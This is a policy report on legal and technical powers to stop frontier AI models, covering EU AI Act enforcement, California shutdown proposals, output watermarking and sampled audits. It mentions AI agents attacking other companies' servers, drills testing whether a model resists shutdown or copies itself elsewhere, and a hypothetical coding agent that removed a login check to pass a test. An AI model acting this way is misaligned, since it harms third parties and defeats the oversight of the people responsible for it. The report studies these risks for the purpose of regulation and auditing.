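Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove the danger. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. The panel comes closest to the role of an auditor, but it can only inform the AI Office.

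Article 91 allows the Commission to request the technical documents that the provider must keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The wording seems broad enough to cover some records of live use, although privacy law would limit what the provider could hand over.

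If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

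With such access the experts can test the model, but they won't necessarily see what it has done for customers. No article requires a random sample of real sessions or sets a number of failures that leads to action. Outside evaluators already run similar tests before release, but a provider that refuses this one risks a fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission cannot shut the model down itself, so a provider willing to pay the fine could keep the model running for a while.

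Read literally, the article requires less evidence for harsher measures. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from exploiting this difference, but the article would be clearer if it set a standard of evidence for each measure.

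The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet was a similar compromise, though it came from a DMV request.

Providers also have a right to be heard. Article 94 borrows the procedure from EU product law, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This exception is essential for AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an order issued after two weeks would have come too late. A provider can challenge a binding measure in the EU courts, but the measure stays in force unless the court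 suspends it.

It is less clear whether these powers would have reached the agents behind that attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 93 refers to restricting a model's availability on the market. That wording fits a public chatbot much better than an internal training run. A provider's duty to manage systemic risk might give the Commission some authority over work inside the laboratory, but most of the failures of 2026 happened in that internal work, which the Act covers least clearly.

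A withdrawal wouldn't reach copies of published weights or answers the model has already given. The marks that the Act separately requires on AI-generated content don't show which answers have become suspect.

No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public between August and late November 2026. Requests for information and structured dialogues can stay confidential, so the Commission may have used these milder powers without the public knowing. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

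### The separate route for AI systems

Most people use a frontier model as part of an *AI system*, such as a chatbot or an agent. National market surveillance authorities, which also check products like toys and electrical goods, supervise most AI systems. If the same company developed both the model and the system, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the AI Office can use the powers of a market surveillance authority.

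Article 79 sets out the steps:

1. The authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. The company has the same right to be heard as the provider of a model.
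3. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries have to take suitable measures too.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the national measure was justified.

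For practices that the Act bans outright, the last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days. The authority has less discretion here than the Commission has over a model, because most of these steps are duties. It can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk, so a provider can't rely on its paperwork alone. (High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or as safety components of products.)

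The rules for high-risk systems also come closest to a sampled audit of live operations. These systems must automatically record events while they run. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and give a national authority access to them on a reasoned request. The Act doesn't require authorities to sample these logs, but an inspector could read a random sample and start the Article 79 procedure after finding a breach. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

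The Act lets some private auditors stop a sale. Certain high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, which must suspend, restrict or withdraw that certificate on much the same terms as for a medical device. A general-purpose model needs no such certificate, so notified bodies have no such power over the model itself.

The Act also requires business customers to suspend their use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authority, if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This duty doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. But many businesses would find it hard to tell a single bad answer from a systematic fault, and they have a commercial reason to assume they have seen only a single bad answer.

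At the end of March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. In April the authority published conditions that included telling users how OpenAI handled their data and letting them object to its use for training. OpenAI met enough of the conditions for the service to return on April 28.

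The Italian halt covered one country, and OpenAI knew what it had to do to end it. Cruise and Anthropic later faced much vaguer conditions for restarting. But the Italian order concerned privacy, and OpenAI could fix much of the problem with notices and forms. Proving that an agent no longer attacks other people's servers would take longer.

### What California has enacted so far

California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down in an emergency, known as a "kill switch". Several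 of the largest developers opposed it.

SB 53 contains neither. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their published commitments. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Company reports help only partly because the law sets a high threshold for what they must report. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground.

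In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate organizations that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable methods for doing so. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up the scheme. The summary mentions no duty for developers to hire an IVO and no power for an IVO to halt a model.

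An early version of SB 813 would have given private auditors more leverage. The Attorney General would have designated bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models, and these bodies would have had to decertify any model that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

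Losing the certificate would have exposed the developer to lawsuits without that protection, roughly as losing a UL Mark does to a manufacturer, but it wouldn't have shut down any model. The plan had a serious weakness: developers would have had a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the consequences. The enacted law dropped both the certificate and the legal protection.

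The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the IVOs in a later draft "super-auditors". Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met California's legal requirements, while IVOs could have judged whether it went well beyond them. The draft would also have required procedures for the state to suspend or terminate an auditor's registration, but auditors still would have had no power to stop a model.

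The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These auditors, too, can only report their findings.

On September 18, Newsom sped up both laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria and application process for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. A second deadline, December 1, 2027, appears to cover the registry of auditors. The order also gave the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law on at least four subjects:

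- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits
- having the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an IVO checking continually that it works
- extending incident reports to losses of control like those of the summer

An executive order can direct state agencies, but imposing these duties on companies takes legislation. For now, California can still sue. The week the state published the agency's recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A court can order a company to stop unlawful conduct, but a lawsuit is a slow way to contain an agent's ongoing attack.

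### The shutdown power that the state report recommends

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that state officials be able to order a model halted at once, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The developer would have the first chance to contain the danger. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act.

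The order would take effect immediately and remain in force during court review, although the developer could ask a judge to block it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passes. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance, UA.News reported.

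These terms address several complaints about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came without a published standard, a hearing or clear conditions for ending it. But "once the imminent danger has passed" could mean once the developer has repaired the model, or merely once the model is switched off. Under the second reading, the state would have to lift the order as soon as the developer complied with it. A law should allow the model to return only after somebody has tested the repair.

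The condition that the developer has failed to act also needs a definition. In July 2026, OpenAI was willing to stop the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't find and shut down the last version until July 29. A regulator could have called that an inability to act, and OpenAI could have answered that it was already working on the problem and an order would have added nothing. A deadline would settle such arguments. For example, the state could be allowed to intervene if the developer hasn't confirmed within a few hours that every copy is off.

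Under the report's proposal, each large developer would have to prepare a Risk Containment Protocol so that a shutdown is possible in practice. The protocol has several layers because switching off a whole model is supposed to be the last resort. According to Al Bayan, the measures include restricting access to systems, disabling autonomous agents and halting training. Developers would have to coordinate these measures with the companies whose cloud servers they rent. In the terms of the invoice agent example, the protocol lists the possible scopes in advance.

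This is a sensible way to avoid the choice Anthropic faced in June, when it had no reliable way to exclude only foreign users. If a developer must build and test the narrower controls in advance, officials can order those instead of a complete halt. The power to halt training also matters because it would cover laboratory work that the EU's Act may not reach.

An IVO would regularly test the protocol, including whether a model can resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. Passing such tests would be useful but limited evidence. By the formula for clean samples, 20 successful drills in a row are still consistent with a switch that fails about one time in seven. A model might also behave differently in a drill than in an emergency. But a single failed drill would prove that the protocol needs work, and the developer would learn this before an emergency.

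The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. If a model's weights have been published, an order to the developer could do little more than stop new downloads from the developer's own site.

The IVO would run the test and report to the state, but it couldn't order a shutdown, even if it had seen the protocol fail. The plan would give the IVO's findings more force than they have today, because officials would also gain the power to set minimum safety standards and require corrective action. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project lists these powers separately from the emergency orders.

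Orders to correct a breach should stay separate from orders that take effect immediately. A missing document or a weak test procedure is a reason to order a correction, and there is usually time to hear the developer before the order binds it. An order should take effect immediately only if waiting for a hearing could cause harm. If the legislature gave both kinds of order immediate effect, officials might be tempted to treat every breach as an emergency.

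A shutdown power is also of little use if officials hear of the danger late. The report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Under a 48-hour rule with a broad enough definition, OpenAI might have had to report the security alert of June 27 by June 29, almost two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. That assumes its staff would have recognised the alert as a critical incident, which they apparently did not.

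The report explicitly leaves it to the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the IVOs, which Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI considers an encouraging sign. The decision matters because the same audit firms behaved differently in Gujarat when the plants no longer hired them. The report suggests the legislature consider having state officials assign the work. The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

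None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A bill passed in the 2027 regular session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. If two-thirds of each house votes for it, it could take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

### Illinois, New York and Congress

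Illinois (SB 315) and New York also have laws on frontier models, which CalMatters describes as similar to SB 53. Both fit the pattern that Perez found in state AI statutes. An auditor in either state can inform the authorities or the public, and a developer that broke the rules might face a penalty, but its model would stay online.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) are still bills in Congress, so neither gives an auditor or official any power yet. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

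A federal law could also override California's. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state order that took a model offline for the whole country would be an obvious target. California could reduce that risk by limiting an order to servers or users in the state, but such an order would not cover a model attacking hospitals in Sacramento from a data centre in Texas.

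### Is switching off a model censorship?

A chatbot produces text that millions of people use to learn and to write. An official who switches it off stops them from receiving that text, and the US constitution makes it very hard for the government to block speech in advance. Opponents of a shutdown power can also argue that the government could use it against a company whose model gives politically unwelcome answers. After the feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon, this worry is plausible.

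Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. Other courts may disagree, and users have their own right to receive information, regardless of who or what produced it.

Supporters of the power have a better reply, which is that a shutdown order can target what a system does, even if its output is speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York use a public health law to close a bookshop whose premises were being used for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to them. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was a form of speech but upheld an order against posting it online,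 because the order targeted what the program could do.

This reasoning applies well to an agent that breaks into other companies' servers, but less well to a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon, since that harm comes from the content of the chatbot's answer. For the chatbot, the state would need a stronger justification and a narrower measure, such as blocking that kind of answer and leaving the rest of the model available. The report's requirement of the least restrictive measure would help in court, and it would help more if the law also forbade officials to consider the political views in a model's answers.

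### May the state stop a model before a hearing?

The other constitutional objection is that a developer could lose its main product before anyone has heard its side. Officials may misunderstand the evidence, which may be technical and partly secret. A later reversal may come too late to save the business, as Pony.ai's case suggests.

American courts nevertheless allow the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors immediately stop a surface mine that endangers the public. The mine operators objected that the inspectors had too much discretion and had issued orders that later proved wrong. The court ruled that the law defined the danger precisely enough and that some mistaken orders didn't make the procedure unfair. The operators could ask for temporary relief,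 and the government had to respond within five days.

Like the mining law, California's plan provides for an immediate halt, then court review and possibly a temporary injunction. To be as likely to survive a court challenge, it would need a similar deadline and an equally careful definition of the danger. The phrase "a serious risk of loss of human control" could describe anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to a model that copies itself across the internet.

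A right to a quick hearing doesn't fully protect the developer's customers, who may depend on the model but have no part in the dispute. In June 2026, one of Anthropic's customers went to court, while Anthropic complied. The legislature could let customers ask the court for an exception, such as a few days to move a hospital's scheduling system to another model. The court could easily grant this for an ordinary corrective order. During an attack, it would have to weigh the hospital's lost service against the harm to the people under attack.

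## How the outputs of a failed AI system can be marked

A mark on an answer, a picture or a piece of program code from an AI system can carry one of three messages:

- *Origin*: an AI system made this.
- *Suspension*: the system that made this has since been suspended, and nobody has checked this output yet.
- *Failure*: somebody checked this output and it failed.

A mark can show where an output came from, that it is suspect, or that it has been cleared. An output's origin never changes, so the provider can record it in the output from the start. Engineers call this information *provenance*. The other two marks depend on later events. A picture made on Monday may become suspect on Friday, when an auditor stops the system, and a reviewer may clear it a week later. A meat inspector can tag a rack of hams because they are still in the plant, but an AI provider seldom knows where its outputs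 have gone.

The provider can instead give each output an identifier and keep an updatable list of each output's status. This works only if the identifier survives whatever people do to the output.

### Watermarks in text and images

Language models write one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In a watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary at random into green and red tokens before each choice. The model then slightly favours the green ones. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a text of $T$ tokens with $g$ green ones gets the score

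$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. A person's text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives a score of 5.7, which chance would produce less than once in ten million texts. Copying the text doesn't change the count. But if someone rewrites half of it, the expected count falls to 120, and about 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts reach that. Short texts are harder still. With 20 tokens, 14 green ones would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time.

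The scheme also needs text where the model can choose among several sensible next tokens. Code often allows only one, so it carries a weaker watermark than prose.

Google marks pictures with SynthID-Image, in which one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and another looks for it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a version that Google offers to partners. The researchers applied 30 everyday edits, such as cropping, compression and filters, to 10,000 photographs. When set to flag 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures by mistake, the detector found 99.98 percent of the marked ones, and 99.72 percent when the edits were at their harshest. The best of seven rival methods found about 91 percent after the everyday edits.

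These are the developer's own results, and they don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. Someone can have another AI model redraw the picture, which may remove the watermark. The detector would also falsely flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures.

The pattern can carry a *payload* of 136 bits, more than enough to give every picture its own number. Reading the number is harder than detecting the pattern. After everyday edits, the decoder read 99.59 percent of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly only about 57 percent of the time. The errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, which would raise that share, but a provider would still want to use some of the bits for error correction.

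Once a picture is circulating, the provider can still change the list entry that its watermark's payload points to, although nobody can change the watermark itself. A payload with a customer number could let the provider trace a picture to an account, while a watermark that only shows AI origin reveals nothing about the user.

### Signed records and provider logs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The provider's software records which tool made the file and computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the provider's certificate. If both checks pass, the provider's key signed this exact file, with practically no risk of a chance error.

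An exact copy of a picture keeps its signed record, but an edit breaks the match between the picture and the record unless the editing software adds a signed record of its own. A screenshot has no record. Gowal and colleagues note that such records often disappear by accident and are trivial to remove on purpose, so a missing record proves nothing about where a picture came from. The provider can make lost records recoverable by storing a copy of each one and putting a watermark in the picture that links to that copy.

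Signed records may reveal more about users than watermarks do, because they can include names, times and places. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code of practice on marking lets companies add further details only if these contain no personal or commercial data.

A provider can also keep the information on its own servers. It gives each output a random identifier and logs this with the output's hash, the time and the model version. Someone who has the output can later submit it to check whether it is in the log. Editing the output can't damage the log, but it can defeat the search, because a hash matches only an unaltered copy. A *fingerprint* stays similar when a picture changes slightly, so it can match an edited copy, but it sometimes matches the wrong picture. False matches become more common as the database grows, so Gowal and colleagues say providers need rules on how long to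 keep fingerprints. That period must be longer than the look-back window, or the provider will delete entries before it needs them.

Logs are useful for text. Mondaq reported that a draft of the EU code let providers fall back on fingerprints or logs where neither signed records nor watermarks are reliable. But logs pose the greatest risk to privacy, because they can give the provider a history of what each customer produced. Storing hashes instead of the outputs helps, though anyone with access to the hashes could still confirm a guess about a short answer by hashing the guess.

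### Status lists

The web already has a way to withdraw trust from something that was valid when issued. Every secure website has a certificate with a serial number. If a thief steals the site's secret key, the authority that issued the certificate can add the serial number to a signed list of revoked certificates, and browsers that check the list will refuse the certificate.

Software registries do something similar with faulty packages. On PyPI, the main registry for Python, the maintainer of a package can "yank" a bad release. Installers then skip it unless a project specifies that exact version, so that existing projects don't break. PyPI's staff can also quarantine a whole project while they investigate. Neither measure removes copies that people have already installed.

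A lookup by serial number almost never confuses two items. Mistakes come mainly from outdated lists and from software that carries on when it gets no answer. Browsers have often carried on because otherwise a broken list server could make websites unreachable. The railway rule of treating a missing signal as a stop signal would be safer for an agent that pays invoices, but an outage of the list would then stop the payments. An output that has lost its identifier can't be looked up.

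When someone asks about a single certificate, the issuing authority learns which website they are visiting. Partly for this reason, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt ended such queries in 2025 and now publishes only whole lists.

The web standards body W3C adopted a compact format for whole lists in the same year. Each item contains the address of a list and a position in it, and the bit at that position gives the item's status. A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression. Software can therefore download the whole list without revealing which item it is checking. The format distinguishes permanent revocations from suspensions, which the issuer can lift. An AI provider could keep one list for suspension marks and another for failure marks. For a billion outputs, each list would be 125 megabytes before compression.

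### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers only the origin of an output. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives providers whose systems were on the market before that date until December 2, 2026 to comply. According to the law firm Cobalt, content in circulation before August 2 needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

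People and businesses that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU's code of practice asks providers to use both signed records and invisible watermarks, with fingerprints or logs optional. C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed records, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, because the codes have limited legal effect.

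Under the European Commission's (2026) July guidelines on Article 50, the marking duty doesn't cover source code, messages that only machines read, or actions such as an agent's web requests. The law firm William Fry thinks the exclusion for code probably covers comments inside it but not separate documentation. On that reading, a coding agent could rewrite a bank's software for two weeks and only the documentation would need a mark. Providers also don't have to record an output's full history.

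The Commission wants detectors to be publicly available and ideally to run on people's own devices. This could weaken the watermarks, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can adjust a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks are particularly easy to remove when the watermarking models are public.

### The look-back window

The marks can cover all outputs produced between the last clean audit and the suspension. But a clean audit doesn't prove that the failures began after it, since finding no failures in 100 sampled outputs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

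The auditor should move the start of the window once the cause is known. If an update introduced the fault on the fifth day, the outputs of the first four days are no longer suspect for that reason. If the faulty version had been running for two months, someone needs to search the older outputs too, which is how the Boar's Head recall grew.

Suppose a software company's coding agent makes 10,000 changes in the two weeks after a clean audit. The auditor then reads a random sample of 100 and finds one in which the agent removed a login check to make a failing test pass. The company's standard forbids this outright, so the auditor suspends the agent's permission to change code.

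One failure in 100 suggests about 100 failures among the 10,000 changes, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 545. The company gives the one bad change a failure mark and clears the 99 that passed. The other 9,900 get a suspension mark. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take 20 reviewers about three weeks, so the order matters:

| Where the change is | Number | What the company does |
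|---|---|---|
| Released to customers, affects logins, payments or personal data | 200 | Checks these first |
| Released to customers, affects anything else | 1,300 | Leaves them running and checks them next |
| In the main code, not yet released | 6,000 | Holds them back from the next release |
| Waiting for approval | 2,400 | Holds them, or discards them and has the work redone |

Seven reviewers can read the first 200 changes in about a day. Until they finish, the company may want to switch off the most sensitive features. The 8,400 unreleased changes can wait, because the hold keeps them from harming customers.

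Meanwhile, a program can search all 9,900 changes for other missing login checks. This is fast, but it finds only the kind of fault the auditor has already seen.

The company can check a sample of the harmless changes instead of reading them all. Perhaps 3,000 of the 6,000 unreleased changes affect only help pages. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and find no mistakes, at most about 1 percent of the 3,000, or 30 changes, are faulty. That is probably acceptable for help pages. The company should sort the changes by the files they altered, not by the agent's own descriptions. For code that controls logins, the standard allows no failures, so someone has to read each change or undo it.

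By the time the agent is stopped, other programmers have built on its work. The company's development tools record which files each change altered and which parts of the program use those files. Suppose these records show that 800 changes by human programmers rely on unchecked changes by the agent. Those 800 changes get a separate status, "depends on unchecked work", which is removed if the agent's changes pass. If one of the agent's changes fails, somebody has to review the work that depends on it, because undoing the agent's change could break that work. It may be safer to repair the fault with a new change.

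Suspect status can't spread through every dependency. Most parts of a large program depend on one another at least indirectly, so the whole product would soon be suspect. The company could limit the status to work that directly uses or changes the agent's code, and extend it only where a check finds a failure.

Repairing the code doesn't undo what happened while it was faulty. If a released product lacked its login check for nine days, the company also has to look for intruders and perhaps warn its customers.

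### Objections to marking

People stop noticing warnings they see all the time, an effect the European Commission calls "banner blindness" in its guidelines. If almost everything on a screen carries an AI label, another label about a suspended system may go unnoticed. But most suspension marks don't need a human reader. The coding company's release software can check the status list and block the 6,000 held changes, while staff see a single message about the delayed release. A visible warning makes sense only for someone who is about to rely on a suspect output, and it should disappear once the output has passed.

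Marks can also discredit sound work. If about 100 of the agent's 10,000 changes are faulty, around 99 percent of the suspension marks are on sound changes. An illustrator might lose a sale because the image model she used is suspended for a fault unrelated to her picture. Wording the mark as "not yet checked" reduces the harm, since that is accurate for both sound and faulty work. The auditor can also limit the marks to outputs of the function that failed, set a deadline for the checks and let owners request an early check. Some people will still lose money over sound work, which is a reason not to suspend a system on weak evidence.

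Somebody could forge a watermark to make a genuine photograph look like the output of a suspended system. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint.

Customers may be unable to find the outputs. If an employee translated a chatbot's answer, pasted it into a report and deleted the original, none of these techniques would reliably find the pasted text. The provider can still notify every account that used the system during the look-back window, and some users will remember what they used it for. Agents are easier to trace because they work through payment systems and code repositories that keep their own records. A contract could require those records to include the model version, which would cover much of the work that can do damage without anyone reading it.

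The hardest objection to answer is that marks can expose private use. If each output has its own identifier, a government or an employer with access to the provider's log could trace an anonymous leaflet to the account that produced it. Suspension marks can avoid this, because everyone who used the same model version in the same week can share one identifier, and the provider can mark the whole batch without knowing who made what. Only a failure mark needs an individual identifier, and providers could reserve those for agents' work inside a business, which usually keeps records of individual changes anyway. Chatbot users, however, can't use a shared identifier to show that a particular answer has passed a check. A user who wanted an answer cleared before the rest of the batch would have to submit it for checking and give up some privacy.

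## What the cases share and how such a power could work for a frontier model

Inspectors, certifiers, regulators and AI companies answer the five questions about a stop power very differently:

| Case | What they check | What leads to a stop | Who may stop what | Marks and holds | How operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meat plants | Plant conditions and samples of meat | One unsanitary condition or a pattern of them | Inspectors tag a rack or machine; district offices remove inspectors | Tags hold the meat; unmarked meat is illegal to sell | The district manager accepts the corrections, then inspectors check weekly |
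| UL | Products picked at surprise visits | A product differs from what UL certified | UL withdraws its label but can't close the factory | The manufacturer removes the label | UL reviews the correction |
| EU medical devices | Files, yearly audits, surprise visits with tests | The manufacturer misses a deadline to fix a breach | The notified body suspends the certificate; authorities order recalls | No new sales without a certificate | The manufacturer satisfies the notified body |
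| Driverless cars in California | Company reports, police notices, recordings on request | A misleading report or an imminent hazard | The DMV restricts or suspends permits | Private owners receive a notice | The DMV decides, without a set test |
| The June 2026 order | One company's report and unpublished government tests | No published standard | The Commerce Department requires a licence | None | The Commerce Secretary decides, on unpublished criteria |
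| AI developers' own pauses | Automated monitoring of their agents | Staff judgement; at OpenAI, also a severe alert that nobody disproves | The company stops anything from a task to all training | None | The company decides |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents and tests | A concern about systemic risk or a breach | The Commission requests a restriction or withdrawal and can fine | Marks of AI origin only | No set conditions |
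| California's plan | Continuing tests by licensed auditors | An imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials order the least restrictive measure | None | The order ends when the danger passes |

None of the AI cases combines a random sample of live use with an outsider's power to stop the system, and none labels outputs as suspect after a failure.

### What the arrangements have in common

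Most authorities that regularly stop things can impose a partial stop before a broader one. A meat inspector can tag a single rack, and the DMV can bar a fleet from freeways while letting it serve city streets. The June order against Anthropic was aimed only at foreign users, but it affected others too because the company couldn't exclude foreign users alone. A partial stop can also cover too little. At Jarratt, FSIS first stopped only the liverwurst line, although all the lines shared a room.

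Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, have both asked California for graded steps. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the letters they sent Governor Newsom in October. Anthropic wants "circuit breakers" that can isolate a single agent, a customer, a deployment environment or a whole model. OpenAI lists stopping a training run, isolating an agent, cutting off its tools or network, and pausing a service.

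Grounds written in advance help only if they are both lawful and precise. FSIS had an exact number of failures at Supreme Beef but no authority to act on it, and at Jarratt its authority was not tied to any number. Precise grounds can still leave out harmful incidents. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of death or injury to about 50 people, Mehr News reported, citing Reuters. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen below that threshold.

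When waiting could hurt somebody, authorities usually stop the operator first and hear its objections afterwards. FSIS tags, the Cruise suspensions and California's plan all work this way. When the evidence is a pattern of poor compliance, authorities usually let the operator respond before stopping it. Anthropic's proposals differ by requiring a judge's approval before the government can stop an operator in any case.

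An identifiable official, such as the district manager for a meat plant, usually lifts the stop. But knowing who decides doesn't help an operator much if the operator doesn't know what that official wants to see. Cruise and Anthropic both had this problem.

Officials also hesitate to use a power with large side effects. The DMV waited 11 days after receiving the full Cruise video, but restricted Waymo within a week of the first November incident, when it could limit the restriction to freeways. Two cases with different facts can't prove that the smaller power explains the faster response. But the Commerce Department used a very large power about a day after Amazon's warning, against a company that officials already distrusted. If an authority has only one large power, its opinion of the company may affect its decision as much as the evidence does.

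### An illustrative design for a coding agent

The following design is illustrative and untested. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its own servers, with two million sessions a week. The agent edits customers' code, runs commands and connects to other computers over the internet. A regulator has licensed an outside auditor to check it.

Each week the auditor draws 6,000 sessions at random, or 0.3 percent of the total. Servers that the agent can't alter record every command. When a session ends, the servers send the auditor a hash of the record, which would reveal any later change. The auditor draws the sample from these hashes after the sessions have ended, so neither the agent nor the company can know in advance which ones people will read. To catch sessions missing from the list of hashes, the auditor compares it with billing records. If the company can't produce a selected record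 within a day, the session counts as a failure, so that losing records doesn't help the company pass.

At ten minutes a session, the reading takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time reviewers. Longer sessions would require more reviewers. An AI model could summarise the sessions, but METR's experience with such summaries is a reason to have people read the actual commands.

The sessions contain customers' code and sometimes their passwords. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tiered access, "clean rooms" and time limits as ways to protect sensitive information during an audit. In this design, reviewers work in a clean room, an isolated workspace from which they can't copy anything. Software hides names, passwords and keys before anyone reads a record. The auditor controls this software because a company that did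 its own redacting could also hide failures. A reviewer who needs to see a hidden detail needs a colleague's approval, and the system logs the request.

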